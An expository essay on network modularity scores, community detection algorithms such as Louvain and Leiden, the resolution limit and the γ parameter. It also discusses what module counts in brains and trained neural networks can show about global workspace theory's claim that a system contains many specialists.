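# Graph modularity measures and the non-uniqueness of network partitions

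## Networks, partitions and the claim that a system contains many specialists

In network science, community detection divides a network into groups whose members connect more strongly to each other than to the rest of the network. Researchers have applied it to friendships, web pages, food webs, the chemistry of cells, brains and trained neural networks. Many methods score possible divisions and search for the one with the highest score. The best-known score is modularity (Q), which compares the number of connections inside the groups with the number expected by chance.

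A search for the best division of a network returns some division whatever the network looks like, and one network often has many good divisions. Finding seven groups therefore does not by itself show that the system has seven components, though some readers infer this and presume that each component has its own job. The inference is tempting for brains because global workspace theory, an influential theory of consciousness, includes the assumption that the brain contains many specialised processors.

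### Graphs, degrees and partitions

A graph consists of nodes and edges that join pairs of nodes. An edge may have a weight, a number that represents the strength of the connection. The degree of a node is the number of edges that touch it or, if the edges have weights, the sum of their weights.

An office of ten people, A to J, can be represented as a network in which each person is a node and the weight of an edge is the number of hours per week that two people spend talking. Any two of A, B and C talk for five hours, as do any two of D, E and F, and any two of G, H, I and J. C and D also talk for three hours, and F and G for one. No other pairs talk. C has a degree of 13 (five hours with A, five with B, three with D), while A has a degree of 10. The edge weights add up to 64 hours.

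A partition divides the nodes into groups so that each node belongs to exactly one. *Resolution limit in community detection*, by Fortunato and Barthélemy, loosely defines a module, also called a community or cluster, as a group of nodes with tighter connections to each other than to the nodes outside it. The office seems to have three modules, ABC, DEF and GHIJ, which together hold 60 of the 64 hours. But C and D talk a fair amount, and someone could reasonably merge their trios, leaving two groups that hold 63 hours. A single group of all ten people holds all 64 but is useless. The share of weight inside groups is therefore not enough to choose a partition, because merging groups never lowers it. The chance term in Q is meant to correct for this.

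Assigning each node to exactly one group is also a simplification. If J spent half the week with A, B and C, a partition would still have to put J either in their group or in another. Some methods allow groups to overlap, but most community detection methods produce partitions.

Ten nodes have 115,975 of them. To see where the number comes from, follow J. Some number k of the other nine people are outside J's group, and there are C(9, k) ways to choose which k (C(9, k) is the number of ways to pick k things out of nine). Those k people can then form groups among themselves in B(k) ways, where B(k) is the number of partitions of k nodes and B(0) counts as 1. Adding up the cases gives

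B(10) = C(9, 0)·B(0) + C(9, 1)·B(1) + … + C(9, 9)·B(9)
= 1 + 9 + 72 + 420 + 1,890 + 6,552 + 17,052 + 31,572 + 37,260 + 21,147
= 115,975.

Only 511 of these partitions have two groups, and 9,330 have three. The commonest kind has five groups, with 42,525 partitions.

The number of partitions grows very quickly after that. Twenty nodes have about 52 trillion partitions, and twenty-five have about 4.6 quintillion (4.6 × 10¹⁸). A computer that scored a billion partitions a second would need about 14 hours for the first set and 147 years for the second. Fortunato and Barthélemy therefore consider exhaustive search infeasible even for relatively small graphs, and the algorithms in use explore only a small part of the space. Greedy methods repeatedly take the step that improves the score most. Simulated annealing sometimes accepts a worse partition to avoid getting stuck, and it gives more accurate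 results but needs much more computation. For a large network, "the best partition" therefore usually means the best one that a search found.

A network with many possible partitions may have few good ones. Nearly all of the 115,975 ways to split the office are absurd because they group people who never speak, such as A with H or B with I. The good partitions might be few and similar, or numerous and quite different from each other, and we have to look at the scores to find out which.

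### Turning a brain or a trained network into a graph

A connectome is a map of the connections in a brain. Its nodes may be single neurons or whole regions, and its edges may be synapses, the fibre tracts that run between regions, or correlations between the activity of two regions. Activity in two regions with no tract between them can rise and fall together because a third region drives both, so a graph of correlations can have edges that a graph of fibres lacks. Because one brain yields several graphs, any claim about its modules needs to specify which graph was used.

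The wiring of a trained artificial network is easier to access, because every connection is stored as a number. In *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021) made each neuron a node, including the inputs and outputs, and drew edges only between neurons in adjacent layers. Each edge's weight is the absolute value of the weight the network learned, so a connection of −2, which pushes the next neuron down, counts the same as one of +2, which pushes it up. The graph also leaves out the biases, the constants that neurons add to their inputs. The networks in their first experiments had four hidden layers of 256 neurons each, which gives too many possible partitions to check them all.

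Filan and colleagues state that their measure depends only on the learned weights, not on the data or how the neurons respond to it. They call it a "graph-theoretic analog" of modularity in the engineering sense, which means having parts with separate functions. To keep the two ideas separate, this section uses "module" for a group in a graph and "specialist" for a part that does a particular job. The literature on consciousness often uses "module" for the second, which is one reason the two get confused.

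### Why anyone counts modules

One practical reason to look for groups in a network is that an engineer who could split a neural network into nearly separate pieces could study them one at a time. This is the use that Filan and colleagues have in mind. In other networks, the groups have turned out to be meaningful. Fortunato and Barthélemy give the example of the web, where communities are sets of pages on the same topic, and add that communities may correspond to important functions.

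Global workspace theory makes it more important to know whether a system contains many specialists. The psychologist Bernard Baars proposed the theory, which compares the mind to a theatre, or to a society with one television station. Many unconscious specialists work in parallel, and a limited central space, the global workspace, takes in one message at a time and broadcasts it to all of them. On this theory, a person is conscious of whatever is being broadcast.

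Global workspace theory takes the existence of many specialists as a premise. Baars (1988), in *A Cognitive Theory of Consciousness*, defines a processor as a fairly unitary set of processes that "work together in the service of a particular function". He calls it a crucial claim of the book that the nervous system contains many such processors and that they run largely outside consciousness. Baars and Franklin (2003) list the same idea first among the theory's minimal assumptions, but state it slightly more cautiously, saying that the brain "can be viewed as" a collection of distributed specialised networks. Dehaene (2026) still presented it in lectures as the starting point. *A Case for AI Consciousness* (2024) uses a thought experiment to argue that the modules matter to the theory. It describes a conscious system with a workspace and parallel modules, removes the modules, and reports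 no strong intuition that what remains would be conscious.

Baars's evidence for the specialists is mostly about behaviour and about what different patches of cortex do. In one kind of experiment he describes, people hear a fragment such as "They all rose" and then quickly decide whether a word on a screen is real English. The sentence makes "rose" a verb, which should speed up recognition of "stood" but not "flower". For the first few hundred milliseconds, though, the sentence makes no difference. Looking up a word's meanings seems to happen automatically, unaffected by the rest of the sentence. Slips are also evidence for specialists, since an action that goes wrong tends to go wrong in whole pieces, as when someone opened a tin of rice pudding for the cat.

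This is decent evidence that the mind has separable functions, but much weaker evidence for any particular number of them, and Baars does not offer a number. He describes reading as a skill made up of letter identification, word identification, eye-movement control, the mapping from letters to sounds, and several levels of linguistic analysis. His definition seems to allow counting reading as one specialist or as half a dozen. He also grants that most functions lack discrete boundaries and may spread widely through the cortex, and that it is hard to determine what the association areas do.

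Dehaene, Kerszberg and Changeux (1998) tie the premise to anatomy in *A neuronal model of a global workspace in effortful cognitive tasks*. They distinguish two "computational spaces" in the brain. One is a set of parallel, functionally specialised processors, which range from the first visual area of the cortex to regions that combine sight and touch. Each processor occupies its own territory of cortex, and its specific local or medium-range connections keep its information inside. The other space is the workspace, a population of neurons with long-range axons that can link any of the processors. They sort the processors into five broad classes (perception, movement, long-term memory, evaluation and attention), but they also do not say how many processors there are.

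Their simulation covered the Stroop task, in which a person sees a colour word printed in a different colour and must name the ink colour. Four units stood for the words, four for the ink colours and four for the spoken names. The network could read a word, or name a colour with no conflicting word, without workspace activity. When it had to name the ink colour despite a conflicting word, it made a series of errors, tried different patterns of workspace activity for about 30 trials, and then settled on one that amplified the colour units and suppressed the word units. The simulation shows how a workspace might use specialists, but not that the brain has them, because the modellers built them into the network.

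This version of the theory, though, is the helpful one for graph clustering. If each processor is a patch of cortex with dense local wiring, then processors ought to appear as modules in a map of that wiring. But Dehaene and colleagues propose that workspace neurons have no area of their own and are spread across many areas in varying proportions. In a graph with regions as nodes, a single node will therefore contain part of a specialist processor and part of the workspace.

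The premise has since appeared in the assessment of AI systems. In *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence*, Butlin, Long and colleagues (2023) derive a list of "indicator properties" from several scientific theories of consciousness and argue that a system with more of them is a better candidate for being conscious. Four come from global workspace theory, and the first is "Multiple specialised systems capable of operating in parallel (modules)". The others require a workspace of limited capacity, broadcast from it to all the modules, and attention that depends on the system's current state and lets the system query the modules one after another.

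Butlin and colleagues' version of the first indicator is less demanding than the 1998 paper's account. The modules may have access to one another's information, and they need not be dedicated components whose functions were fixed before training. Butlin and colleagues allow that a system with more independent and more differentiated modules might be a better candidate, but they think the theory is most plausible when it emphasizes the process that integrates the modules rather than the modules' exact character. A neural network could in principle satisfy this indicator with no visible clusters in its weights.

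### Three claims

The argument "the algorithm found N modules, so the system contains N specialists" relies on three separate claims, and evidence for one is easily mistaken for evidence for another.

The grouping claim is that more of the network's weight lies inside groups than would be expected by chance. To test it, researchers compare the network with random networks that share some of its features, such as its size and node degrees, or its set of weights in shuffled order. The office network passes this minimum requirement easily, as do many real networks.

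The uniqueness claim is that one partition is better than all the others, and by enough that the number of groups in it is a fact about the network and not about the method or its settings. A network can be strongly grouped without having a unique best partition. For example, suppose a hundred houses stand around a circular street, and each household talks only to its three nearest neighbours on either side, and equally with each. If the ring is divided into ten arcs of ten houses, most of the talking falls inside the arcs, far more than if the same households had picked their contacts at random. Moving every cut along by one house gives a different partition, but by symmetry any score that depends only on the connections is exactly the same. There are ten such partitions, all equally good, and nothing in the network favours one of them.

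The specialist claim is that each group does a particular job. Even a carefully chosen partition cannot establish this, because the graph does not record jobs. Suppose A, B and C talk so much because their desks are next to each other, but A keeps the accounts, B handles sales and C repairs the machines. Suppose also that B, E and H carry out the safety inspections from a shared checklist and hardly need to speak. Then ABC is a good module but not a specialist, and B, E and H do one job together despite belonging to three different modules. To discover this, someone would have to watch what B, E and H do, or send them home for a week and see which work stops.

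## The modularity score and the comparison with chance

The modularity score, Q, is the share of edges inside groups minus the share that would fall inside the same groups by chance. Newman and Girvan (2004) devised it in *Finding and evaluating community structure in networks* to tell which of the splits their algorithms produced, if any, was good. The algorithms split a network step by step, from one group down to single nodes, and would do this even to a completely random network.

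For a network with L edges, the score is

Q = Σ [ e/L − (d/2L)² ],

where the sum runs over the modules, e is the number of edges inside a module and d is the sum of the degrees of its nodes. The fraction e/L is the observed share of edges inside the module, and (d/2L)² is the share expected by chance.

The chance share comes from the null model of Q, a random network made by cutting every edge of the original in the middle and joining the loose ends in pairs at random. Of the 2L loose ends, d belong to the module, so a given end lies in the module with probability d/2L, and both ends of a new edge lie there with a probability of about (d/2L)². Every node keeps its degree, but nothing else about the original wiring is preserved. Keeping the degrees matters because chance alone often joins well-connected nodes to each other, and their edges would otherwise count as evidence of a module.

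Two triangles joined by a single edge form a network with six nodes and seven edges. The two nodes on the joining edge have degree 3 and the other four have degree 2, so the degrees in each triangle add up to 7, out of 14 for the whole network.

| Partition | Observed share | Chance share | Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two triangles | 6/7 = 0.857 | 2 × (7/14)² = 0.5 | 0.357 |
| One group | 7/7 = 1 | (14/14)² = 1 | 0 |
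| Six single nodes | 0 | 4 × (2/14)² + 2 × (3/14)² = 0.173 | −0.173 |

A single group always scores 0, because all the edges lie inside it in both the real network and the null model. Putting each node in its own group gives a score below 0, because the null model allows edges from a node to itself and the real network has none. The formula also slightly overestimates the share of edges expected inside groups by chance, because it ignores the fact that an edge end cannot join itself. For the two triangles, the formula gives 0.5 and the exact share is 6/13, or 0.46, but this error vanishes as networks grow.

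With weighted edges, sums of weights replace the counts. The office of ten people, A to J, scores 0.573 with its three groups. Merging the two trios lowers the score to 0.483, although it raises the share of hours inside groups from 94% to 98%. Q also has versions for directed connections, which run from one neuron to another but not necessarily back. *Modeling and simulation of neocortical micro- and mesocircuitry (Part I, anatomy)* uses one, with a null model that takes direction into account.

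The null model lets any node connect to any other, however far apart they are. Good, de Montjoye and Clauset (2009) point out in *The performance of modularity maximization in practical contexts* that real systems rarely work like that. Axons, for example, have limited length. A network with mostly local connections therefore differs from the null model whether or not it has anything we would call modules.

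### Searching for the highest score

Finding the partition with the highest Q is computationally hard. Brandes, Delling and colleagues (2006) proved this in *Maximizing Modularity is hard* by converting a puzzle into a network. The puzzle is to sort a list of numbers into sets of three that all have the same sum. The network has one clique (a group in which every node connects to every other) for each set, and one extra node for each number. The node for the number 7, for example, connects to seven nodes in every clique. The best partition puts each clique in its own module and shares out the extra nodes among them, and Q reaches a certain value only if the numbers in every module have the same sum. A quick method for maximising Q on every network would therefore also solve the puzzle quickly. But the puzzle is NP-complete, which means that a quick method for it would yield quick methods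 for a huge range of problems that have no known quick method, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

Finding a nearly optimal partition is also hard. *Network Clustering via Maximizing Modularity* (2016) proves that, for networks that may have several edges between the same two nodes, it is NP-hard to decide whether any partition scores above zero. Unless NP-complete problems can be solved quickly, no quick method can therefore guarantee even 1% of the maximum score on every such network. *The parameterised complexity of computing the maximum modularity of a graph* (2018) mentions an exception for some families of networks in which a few nodes have very many connections. These results concern the worst cases. On ordinary networks, heuristics (methods without guarantees) often find high scores.

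In *Fast unfolding of communities in large networks*, Blondel, Guillaume and colleagues (2008) described one of the most popular heuristics, now known as the Louvain algorithm. It starts with every node in its own module and visits the nodes one at a time. At each visit it calculates how much Q would change if the node moved into each neighbour's module, and makes the best move if that raises Q. When no single move helps, it collapses each module into one node, adds up the weights between modules, and starts again on the smaller network. It stops when nothing changes.

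The two triangles have nodes 1, 2, 3 and 4, 5, 6, and an edge joins nodes 3 and 4. Node 1 joins node 2, which raises Q by 0.102. Joining node 3 would raise it by only 0.082, because node 3 has a higher degree and an edge to it is more likely by chance. Node 3 then joins nodes 1 and 2, which raises Q by 0.163, compared with 0.051 for joining node 4. Nodes 4, 5 and 6 also end up together, and Q rises from −0.173 to 0.357. The algorithm then treats each triangle as a single node and stops, because merging the two would lower Q by 0.357.

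The algorithm's result can depend on the order in which it visits the nodes. In preliminary tests by Blondel and colleagues, the order had little effect on the score, but two partitions with similar scores can still differ considerably. The algorithm processed a web graph of 118 million nodes in 152 minutes.

Louvain also has a defect that went largely unnoticed for a decade. A node that bridges two parts of a module can move to a neighbouring module, which may leave the two parts in one module with no connection between them. *From Louvain to Leiden* (Traag, Waltman and van Eck, 2018) found that up to 25% of Louvain's modules in its experiments were badly connected and up to 16% were disconnected. A disconnected module can never belong to the best partition, since splitting it loses no edges and lowers the chance share. The paper's Leiden algorithm re-examines each module before collapsing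 it and can split it into better-connected pieces. It provably returns connected modules, and in the paper's benchmarks it was faster than Louvain and found better partitions. When it maximises Q, however, it is still subject to the flaws of Q itself.

### High scores in networks without modules

Newman and Girvan wrote that networks with strong communities typically score between 0.3 and 0.7, and some researchers treat a score above about 0.3 as a sign of modular structure. Several kinds of network with no obvious modules easily exceed that score.

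The simplest example is a ring of 100 nodes, each with one edge to the next node on either side. Dividing the ring into ten arcs of ten nodes puts nine edges inside each arc, so 90 of the 100 edges lie inside arcs. Each arc also has a tenth of the total degree, so the share of edges expected inside arcs by chance is 10 × (1/10)² = 0.1, and Q = 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. No other partition of this ring scores higher, but moving the cuts along one node at a time gives ten partitions with the same score. Each edge crosses a boundary in exactly one of the ten.

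The number of arcs in the best partition depends on the ring's length and doesn't reflect real groups. Guimerà, Sales-Pardo and Amaral (2004), in *Modularity from Fluctuations in Random Graphs and Complex Networks*, calculated that a ring of S nodes divided into r equal arcs scores 1 − r/S − 1/r. The score is highest when r is the square root of S, where it equals 1 − 2/√S. A ring of 400 nodes therefore has 20 "modules" and scores 0.9, and a ring of 10,000 nodes has 100 and scores 0.98. The number of arcs and the score also depend on how far the connections reach. On the circular street of a hundred houses, where each household talks to three neighbours on either side, the best partition has seven arcs and scores about 0.72.

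Grids give similar results. A 100-by-100 grid of nodes that wraps around at the edges scores 0.91 when divided into 25 equal squares. Guimerà and colleagues conclude that networks laid out in a space of few dimensions have high modularity, and give the roads of Europe as an example. The cortex is a thin sheet, so to the extent that its neurons connect mainly to nearby ones, its geometry alone would produce a high Q.

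Random graphs are more surprising, because they have no layout at all. Guimerà and colleagues considered graphs of 200 nodes in which each pair has a 2% chance of an edge, or about 400 edges in total. A random division of such a graph into seven equal groups puts about eight edges inside each group. But there are so many possible divisions that some have far more by chance, and they calculated that one with about 36 edges in each group typically exists. That division scores 7 × 36/400 − 1/7, or about 0.49, which is in the middle of Newman and Girvan's range for strong communities.

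The chance term does not correct for this, because it estimates how many edges would fall inside groups chosen without looking at the edges, whereas a search chooses groups to fit the edges. The problem is worst in sparse graphs and shrinks as nodes gain connections.

Bagrow (2012), in *Communities and bottlenecks*, found even higher scores in trees, which are connected networks without loops. Any connected group of n nodes in a tree contains n − 1 edges, the fewest that can connect it, so no part of a tree is unusually dense. In one example, the root has 11 children, each child has 10 children, and so on to the fourth generation, for 12,222 nodes in total. If each of the 11 branches is a module and the root is a module by itself, only 11 of the 12,221 edges run between modules. The observed share is almost 1, the chance share is about 1/11, and Q is about 0.91. On random trees, the Louvain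 algorithm found partitions that scored 0.98.

Whether these scores are mistakes depends on what a module is. A branch is very well separated because it has a single edge to the rest of the tree, but it is as sparse inside as a connected group can be. Bagrow claims only that bottlenecks are enough to produce a high Q without any dense groups, not that trees lack communities. Clauset, Newman and Moore (2004), in *Finding community structure in very large networks*, had already conceded in a footnote that the search for communities is "somewhat ill-posed" because they had not precisely defined a community. Bagrow also warns that missing data can raise Q, because a network becomes more like a tree as it loses edges. This could affect any connectome that leaves out some of the brain's connections.

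### Why larger networks score higher

Even among networks that clearly have modules, Q depends on how many there are. Good and colleagues consider a network of k similar modules, each with e edges inside it and x edges that lead to other modules. Its score is

Q = 1/(1 + x/2e) − 1/k.

The first fraction, the share of edges inside modules, stays the same as more modules of the same kind join the network. The chance share, 1/k, shrinks, so Q rises. In a ring of five-node cliques joined by single edges, e = 10 and x = 2. If each clique is a module, Q is 0.709 for five cliques, 0.867 for 24 and 0.908 for a thousand, though the cliques are equally well defined in all three networks. In a large enough ring, merging neighbouring cliques raises Q further, an effect of the resolution limit, and the maximum approaches 1 as the ring grows.

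This helps to explain the very high scores of very large networks. The web graph of 118 million nodes that Blondel and colleagues analysed scored 0.984, and another with 39 million nodes scored 0.979. The true maximum for each is at least as high, since a search may miss the best partition. Good and colleagues argue that such scores may mean only that the networks are very different from a random graph with the same degrees, not that they are particularly modular.

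We therefore can't directly compare the scores of different networks. *Associative linking for collaborative thinking*, a study of links that users make between posts in online question-and-answer communities, lists a score of 0.911 for a philosophy network with 2,261 nodes and 0.636 for an Earth science network with 41. Some of that gap, perhaps all of it, comes from size, so the scores are poor evidence that the philosophy network has better-defined modules. The same caution applies to the connectomes of two species, or to two neural networks of different widths.

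### Testing against rewired networks

The usual remedy is to compare a network with randomised copies of itself. Each copy is made by repeatedly picking two edges at random, such as a–b and c–d, and swapping their ends to get a–d and c–b. Every node keeps its degree, but after enough swaps little else of the original wiring is left. Researchers then run the same search on many such copies and see how often a copy scores as high as the original. This step is essential because it lets the copies benefit from partitions that score high by chance as much as the original does.

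*Modularity in Protein Complex and Drug Interactions Reveals New Polypharmacological Properties* compares the modularity of two networks with that of randomised networks. A network of 657 drugs scored 0.776, against about 0.146 for the randomised networks, and a network of 723 protein complexes scored 0.650, against about 0.119. Gaps this large can't plausibly be explained by luck in the search for a partition.

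The plain ring fails this test, as it should. All its nodes have two edges, so swapping edge ends can only produce one or more rings, which score about as high. But the circular street passes with a score of about 0.72, while a formula that Guimerà and colleagues propose for random graphs gives only about 0.38 for 100 nodes with six connections each. Since the street has no unique best partition, a significant Q can support the grouping claim but not the uniqueness claim.

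A significant score also shows only that the network differs from one particular null model. Bagrow tested each module separately by estimating how likely its worst-connected member was to have so many neighbours there by chance. Every branch of his regular trees passed, despite being as sparse as possible. He also ran the Louvain algorithm on a genealogy of 133,319 mathematicians, with edges between advisers and students. The resulting partition scored 0.951, but only about 2.4% of the modules passed the test. Bagrow cautions that the modules that failed could still be meaningful, for example as schools of mathematics.

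A significant score also does not explain why a network has groups. *A Big World Inside Small-World Networks* notes that a Q above that of rewired networks does not prove that modularity is a design principle, since modularity may be a by-product of how the network grew, for example by gene duplication. The study therefore compared a power grid and a metabolic network with artificial networks grown by preferential attachment, in which new nodes tend to connect to nodes that already have many connections. The real networks scored significantly higher, and the study concludes that modularity may have been directly favoured in them. This conclusion seems premature for the power grid, because power lines mostly join nearby places and a growth model that ignores distance cannot rule out geography as the cause.

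To show that modules correspond to something real, researchers need information that is not in the graph. Blondel and colleagues knew the languages of 2.6 million customers of a Belgian phone company, whom they linked in a graph with edges weighted by the calls between them. Their algorithm did not use the languages, yet in all but one of the 36 modules with more than 10,000 members, over 85% of the members spoke the same language. Newman and Girvan knew how a karate club of 34 members had split in two after a dispute over fees. When they stopped one version of their method at two groups, it placed every member on the correct side. But a partition into four groups had a higher modularity score, and the Louvain algorithm also ends with four.

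## The resolution limit and the tunable resolution parameter

The number of modules in the highest-scoring partition depends partly on the size of the whole network. Two groups that score best as separate modules in a small network may score better as a single module in a larger one, even if the groups themselves are unchanged. Fortunato and Barthélemy called this the resolution limit. The usual remedy is to multiply the chance term in Q by an adjustable number, γ, but the researcher must then choose γ, and that choice affects the number of modules.

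### When merging two modules raises the score

Suppose two modules have total degrees d₁ and d₂, and e₁₂ edges run between them. Merging them puts those edges inside a module, so the observed share rises by e₁₂/L. The chance share rises too, from (d₁/2L)² + (d₂/2L)² to ((d₁ + d₂)/2L)², which is an increase of d₁d₂/2L². The merger therefore changes Q by

ΔQ = (1/L) × (e₁₂ − d₁d₂/2L),

and it raises Q whenever

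e₁₂ > d₁d₂/2L.

The right-hand side is the number of edges that the null model predicts between the two modules. In *Quality functions in community detection*, Fortunato (2007) derives it from the loose ends, much like the chance share inside a single module. A random edge can join the two modules in either direction, each with probability (d₁/2L) × (d₂/2L), and there are L edges. The rule ignores how the edges inside each module are arranged, so it gives the same result for two cliques as for two trees with the same total degrees.

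In the office of ten people, the trios ABC and DEF have total degrees of 33 and 34, and the whole office talks for 64 hours a week. The null model predicts 33 × 34/128, or about 8.8 hours, between the trios. They actually talk for three hours, all between C and D, so merging them lowers Q. If a larger firm buys the office, and its own staff talk to each other for 400 hours a week but never to the ten newcomers, the total rises to 464 hours and the prediction falls to about 1.2 hours. Merging the trios then raises Q, although the conversations among the ten have not changed. This happens once the total exceeds 187 hours.

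Fortunato describes the same effect in a growing network. Two circles of friends become connected when someone in one befriends someone in the other, and two cliques elsewhere in the network then merge. He calls this odd, since neither the cliques nor their surroundings have changed.

### Thirty cliques in a ring

Fortunato and Barthélemy illustrate the problem with 30 cliques of five nodes, arranged in a ring, with one edge between each clique and the next. A drawing of this network plainly shows 30 groups. Each clique has ten edges inside and one to each neighbour, for a total degree of 22, and the network has 330 edges. The null model predicts 22²/660, or 0.73 edges, between two neighbouring cliques. The actual number is one, so merging the two cliques increases modularity.

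| Partition | Observed share | Chance share | Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 separate cliques | 300/330 = 0.909 | 1/30 = 0.033 | 0.876 |
| 15 pairs of neighbours | 315/330 = 0.955 | 1/15 = 0.067 | 0.888 |

Grouping the cliques in pairs gives a higher modularity than keeping them separate, so a perfect search would return 15 modules. There are two equally good ways to pair the cliques. A better algorithm would not help, because the problem is the score itself, though a search that falls short of the maximum might find the separate cliques by accident.

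In a ring of five-node cliques, merging adjacent cliques into pairs gives higher modularity than keeping them separate when the ring has more than 22 cliques. At 22 the two partitions tie, and below that the separate cliques score higher. Good and colleagues extend the calculation to larger groups. Groups of three cliques score higher than pairs when the ring has more than 66 cliques, and in general groups of n score higher than groups of n − 1 when it has more than 11n(n − 1). In a ring of 1,000 cliques, the highest-scoring partition therefore has 100 modules of ten cliques each.

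If two modules have the same total degree d and one edge between them, merging them raises Q when d²/(2L) is less than one, that is, when d is below √(2L). Each internal edge adds two to the total degree, so this corresponds to roughly √(L/2) internal edges per module. Fortunato and Barthélemy give a looser threshold, warning that a module is most likely to conceal smaller ones when it has about √(2L) internal edges or fewer. In a network with a million edges, the strict threshold is about 700 internal edges, the number in a clique of 38 nodes. If 38 people in that network all knew each other, and one of them knew one member of another such group, Q would be higher with all 76 people in one module.

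That is the most favourable case, because the modules are almost as well separated as possible. The threshold rises when modules share more edges with each other, and for a pair that barely qualify as modules it reaches L/4, a quarter of all the edges in the network. The problem can also occur in networks with few modules. In an example from Fortunato and Barthélemy with only four cliques, two of 20 nodes and two of five, the partition with the highest modularity merges the two small ones.

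They conclude that the result alone can't show whether a module found by maximising Q is one module or several, and they recommend looking inside each. This works on the ring of cliques. If we cut out a pair of cliques and maximise Q on those ten nodes alone, L is only 21 and the two cliques separate easily.

Mariani, Palazzi and colleagues (2020), in *Absence of a resolution limit in in-block nestedness*, tried something similar on 82 real networks, most of them ecological, with between 50 and 1,000 nodes. They maximised Q, deleted the edges between the modules, and repeated both steps until the partition stopped changing. They did the same with in-block nestedness, a rival score that rewards groups whose less connected members share the neighbours of the better connected ones. Q needed substantially more rounds than in-block nestedness on every network. They caution that some of the extra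 rounds may come from searches that missed the best partition.

Repeated splitting can also invent modules. If we cut one of the ten arcs out of the plain ring of 100 nodes and maximise Q on it, it splits into one piece of four nodes and two of three, and the piece of four then splits into two pairs. So a partition that survives several rounds of inspection has passed a real test, but if it keeps splitting, the smaller pieces are not necessarily its true parts.

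### The null model as the cause

Good and colleagues argue that the resolution limit comes from the assumption that edges between modules are random, rather than from a preference for modules of a certain size. As a network grows, the null model spreads a module's outside edges over more and more possible partners, so the expected number of edges between any two modules shrinks towards zero. In an unweighted network the actual number is always a whole number, so once the network is large enough, even a single edge between two modules exceeds the expectation.

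They demonstrate this by altering the ring of cliques. Each clique keeps its ten internal edges, but instead of one edge to each of two neighbours, it has very weak edges to all the other cliques, with a combined weight of two. Its total degree is still 22 and the network's total weight is still 330. With 30 cliques, the weight between any two is 2/29, or 0.07, well below the expected 0.73. Adding cliques reduces both numbers, but the expected weight stays about eleven times the actual weight, so merging cliques never increases modularity. The two networks have the same amounts of weight inside and outside their modules, yet only the ring has a resolution limit.

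Most real networks are more like the ring, since a node usually interacts with a limited set of others. Sparse networks are especially prone to the resolution limit, because even a network drawn from the null model will have single edges between some groups whose expected number of edges is less than one.

It isn't clear that a network always has one right number of modules, though a score with a better null model might find it where it exists. Fortunato points out that two partitions with the same number of modules are fairly easy to compare, since moving nodes between groups turns one into the other, but that comparing three small modules with the one large module they form is a different kind of question. Both descriptions may be correct at different levels. He also notes that adding up the modules' contributions, as Q does, is only one option. If we average them instead, the ideal network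 for the score has two modules, however large the network is.

Good and colleagues make a similar point about the word "intuitive". To call the 30 cliques the correct answer, we need an idea of a module that does not come from Q, and nobody knows whether our intuitions about modules are consistent with each other. I still think Q clearly fails on the clique ring, because few people would accept a definition of "module" that excludes a five-node clique merely because there are 29 others.

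### Gamma

Reichardt and Bornholdt proposed the most common remedy, which is to weight the chance term:

Q(γ) = Σ [ e/L − γ(d/2L)² ].

With γ = 1 this is the ordinary Q. A higher γ raises the cost of large modules and gives more and smaller ones, and a lower γ does the opposite. The merging rule becomes

e₁₂ > γ × d₁d₂/2L.

In the ring of 30 cliques, merging two neighboring cliques increases modularity only if the single edge between them exceeds the expected number of edges multiplied by the resolution parameter, which is 0.73γ. This is true only when γ is below about 1.36, so the cliques stay separate above that value.

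But if γ is too high, the cliques break up. The first nodes to leave are those with an edge to a neighbouring clique. Such a node has degree 5, the rest of its clique has a total degree of 17, and four edges connect them. The node stays while 4 is greater than γ × 5 × 17/660, that is, while γ is below about 31. The best partition of the ring is therefore as follows:

| γ | Best partition | Number of modules |
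|---|---|---|
| 0.23 to 0.45 | groups of three cliques | 10 |
| 0.45 to 1.36 | pairs of cliques | 15 |
| 1.36 to 31 | single cliques | 30 |
| above 41 | single nodes | 150 |

Any γ from 1.4 to 30 recovers the 30 cliques, a wide range that excludes the conventional value of 1. Between γ = 31 and γ = 41, the cliques split in stages. A module count for a brain or any other network means little unless the researchers also report their γ. Scores at different values of γ are not comparable either, because a single group containing the whole network scores 1 − γ rather than always 0.

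### Modules of very different sizes

Tuning γ works easily on the ring of cliques because all its modules are the same size. *Limitation of multi-resolution methods in community detection* (Xiang and Hu, 2011) builds rings that mix large and small cliques. The first has six cliques of 16 nodes and twelve of 6 nodes, with two small cliques between neighboring large ones. At γ = 1 the small cliques merge in pairs, giving twelve modules. By the merging rule, the small cliques separate once γ passes about 1.8, and the large ones stay whole until about 7.6, so values in between recover all 18 cliques.

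The second ring is the same except that the large cliques have 48 nodes. This adds thousands of edges, so the small cliques now separate only when γ exceeds about 14. But the large cliques start to lose nodes at a γ of about 6 and almost immediately break up into single nodes. There are twelve modules below that point, 294 just above it (288 of them single nodes from the large cliques), and 300 once the small cliques separate. No value of γ gives the 18 modules, although each is a clique with only two edges to the outside.

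The failure depends on the contrast between the modules, not on the size of the whole network. Both thresholds are proportional to L, so adding edges elsewhere never reverses their order. Xiang and Hu find that γ fails when the total degree of the small modules is less than roughly the square root of that of the large ones. In the second ring, the small cliques have a total degree of 32, which is below the square root for the large ones, about 48.

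Cliques are the hardest modules to break up, so realistic modules split more easily. *Limits of modularity maximization in community detection* (Lancichinetti and Fortunato, 2011) considers a module whose internal edges are random. Such a module has no parts, but by chance some cuts through it always cross fewer edges than others. If its nodes have an average degree of 20, the best cut into two halves crosses only about a third of its edges, while an arbitrary cut would cross half. A high enough γ therefore splits the module along the best cut.

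One example network consists of a random module and two small cliques, all three joined by single edges. The cliques stay separate only if the resolution parameter γ is high enough, and the random module stays whole only if γ is low enough. When the cliques have 13 nodes each and the random module has an average degree of 100, some value of γ meets both conditions only if the random module has fewer than about 230 nodes.

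They then tested this on artificial networks of 10,000 and 50,000 nodes with known modules. In the smaller networks, the modules ranged from ten to 1,000 nodes. They tried many values of γ, and at every one at least 10% of the nodes, and considerably more in some networks, ended up in a module that had been wrongly merged or split. The search algorithm did not cause these errors, because the partitions it found scored higher than the true ones. The modules were also detectable, since two algorithms with no resolution parameter, Infomap and OSLOM, did clearly better. Infomap found the right partition in all the tests of this kind with 10,000 nodes.

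This is strong evidence against using a single γ on networks with a broad range of module sizes, but weaker evidence against γ in general. When module sizes in the test networks varied less, from 10 to 50 nodes or from 20 to 100, the best values of γ beat both Infomap and OSLOM. But researchers with a real network don't know the range of sizes in advance. If they suspect a problem, they can't fix the partition just by looking inside each module, because some modules will be too big and others will be fragments. Lancichinetti and Fortunato suspect that any method that optimises one score for the whole network has this weakness, including Infomap on large enough networks.

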